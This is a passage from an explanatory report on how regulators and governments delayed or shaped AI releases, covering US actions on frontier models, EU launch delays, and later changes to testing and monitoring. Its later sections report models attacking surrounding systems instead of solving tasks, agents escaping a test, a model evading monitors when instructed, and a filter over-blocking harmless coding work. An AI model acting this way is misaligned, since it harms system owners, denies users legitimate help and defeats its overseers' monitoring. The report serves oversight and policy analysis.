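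| Fable 5 | Public release with strong safeguards | No access for foreign nationals | Offline for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Open launch | Selected partners first | Broad release about 13 days later |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delay, with limits on cyber abilities | No public request | A delay of some weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation | No public request | Successor released in November |

The capabilities of GPT-5.6 prompted the request over that model, and a flaw in Fable's safeguards prompted the order against it. Neither action concerned agents escaping from a test, the subject of most of the later letters and hearings.

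### Late launches in Europe

Regulators in Europe have a longer record of delaying AI products, mostly under laws on privacy and competition.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 21, 2023, in the US and UK | July 13, 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information about privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
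| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |

Google's chatbot Bard is the clearest case of oversight changing a release date, because the original plan, the delay and the regulator's reasons are all known. In June 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but had not supplied a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched it there a month later, after making changes. The regulator accounts for only about one month of the nearly four months between Bard's first release and its EU release, because Google had already left the EU out of its earlier launches.

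Meta's explanation for its delay in Europe is less convincing. In June 2024, after the regulator asked it to postpone training on Europeans' posts, the company said it could not launch its assistant there because without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". The following March it launched a text-only version, before it had trained on those posts. The regulator's request clearly disrupted Meta's plans, but Meta could apparently have released a limited version sooner.

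Apple said in June 2024 that the Digital Markets Act might force it to weaken the security of its products by opening them to competitors. It was fighting the law at the time and had an interest in making it look harmful. Language support may instead have delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones, since the features arrived in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. But people in the EU could use them in English on a Mac from October, which supports Apple's account because the law's strictest duties applied to the iPhone's operating system and not to the Mac's.

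None of these delays followed a security incident or involved the AI Act's rules for frontier models. They also affected consumer products built around AI, which a company can hold back in one region while still selling the underlying models there. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on a single day in July 2026, but the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act against such models until a month later.

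No published study appears to measure how much regulation changes AI release dates. This is hard to measure, mainly because there are few frontier releases each year and almost no public record of planned releases. A researcher could compare the gap between American and European launches before and after a new law, using products the law does not cover as a control group. Better still, regulators could require developers to file their planned dates in confidence and record the reason for every change.

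The closest evidence concerns phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and finds that the EU's data protection law led about a third of existing apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. The study measured whether apps came out at all, not how late they were. Most app makers also had far less money for lawyers than OpenAI or Google.

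### Changes to testing, monitoring and access

Release dates alone do not show every restriction, because a developer under pressure can keep its launch date and change what it launches. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a vetted-access programme called Daybreak Blue.

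OpenAI changed its monitoring more than its launch schedule. Before the breach, it mainly monitored the internal uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With Astra, it also began monitoring customers' use of tools for signs that the model was exceeding its authority.

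Testing became stricter too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff could use Astra internally only after it had passed an alignment evaluation. The company also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack. The test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

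That result is encouraging but may be misleading, because Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. The company was therefore spending much more on monitoring as its models became harder to monitor.

OpenAI began these changes before Congress got involved. It restricted its models' ability to run code in research systems immediately after the breach, and the first congressional letter came on July 31. Lawmakers may have encouraged the company to go further.

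Anthropic's changes in June were more directly connected to government action. To get Fable 5 back online, the company worked with officials on a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and substantial computing power for testing them.
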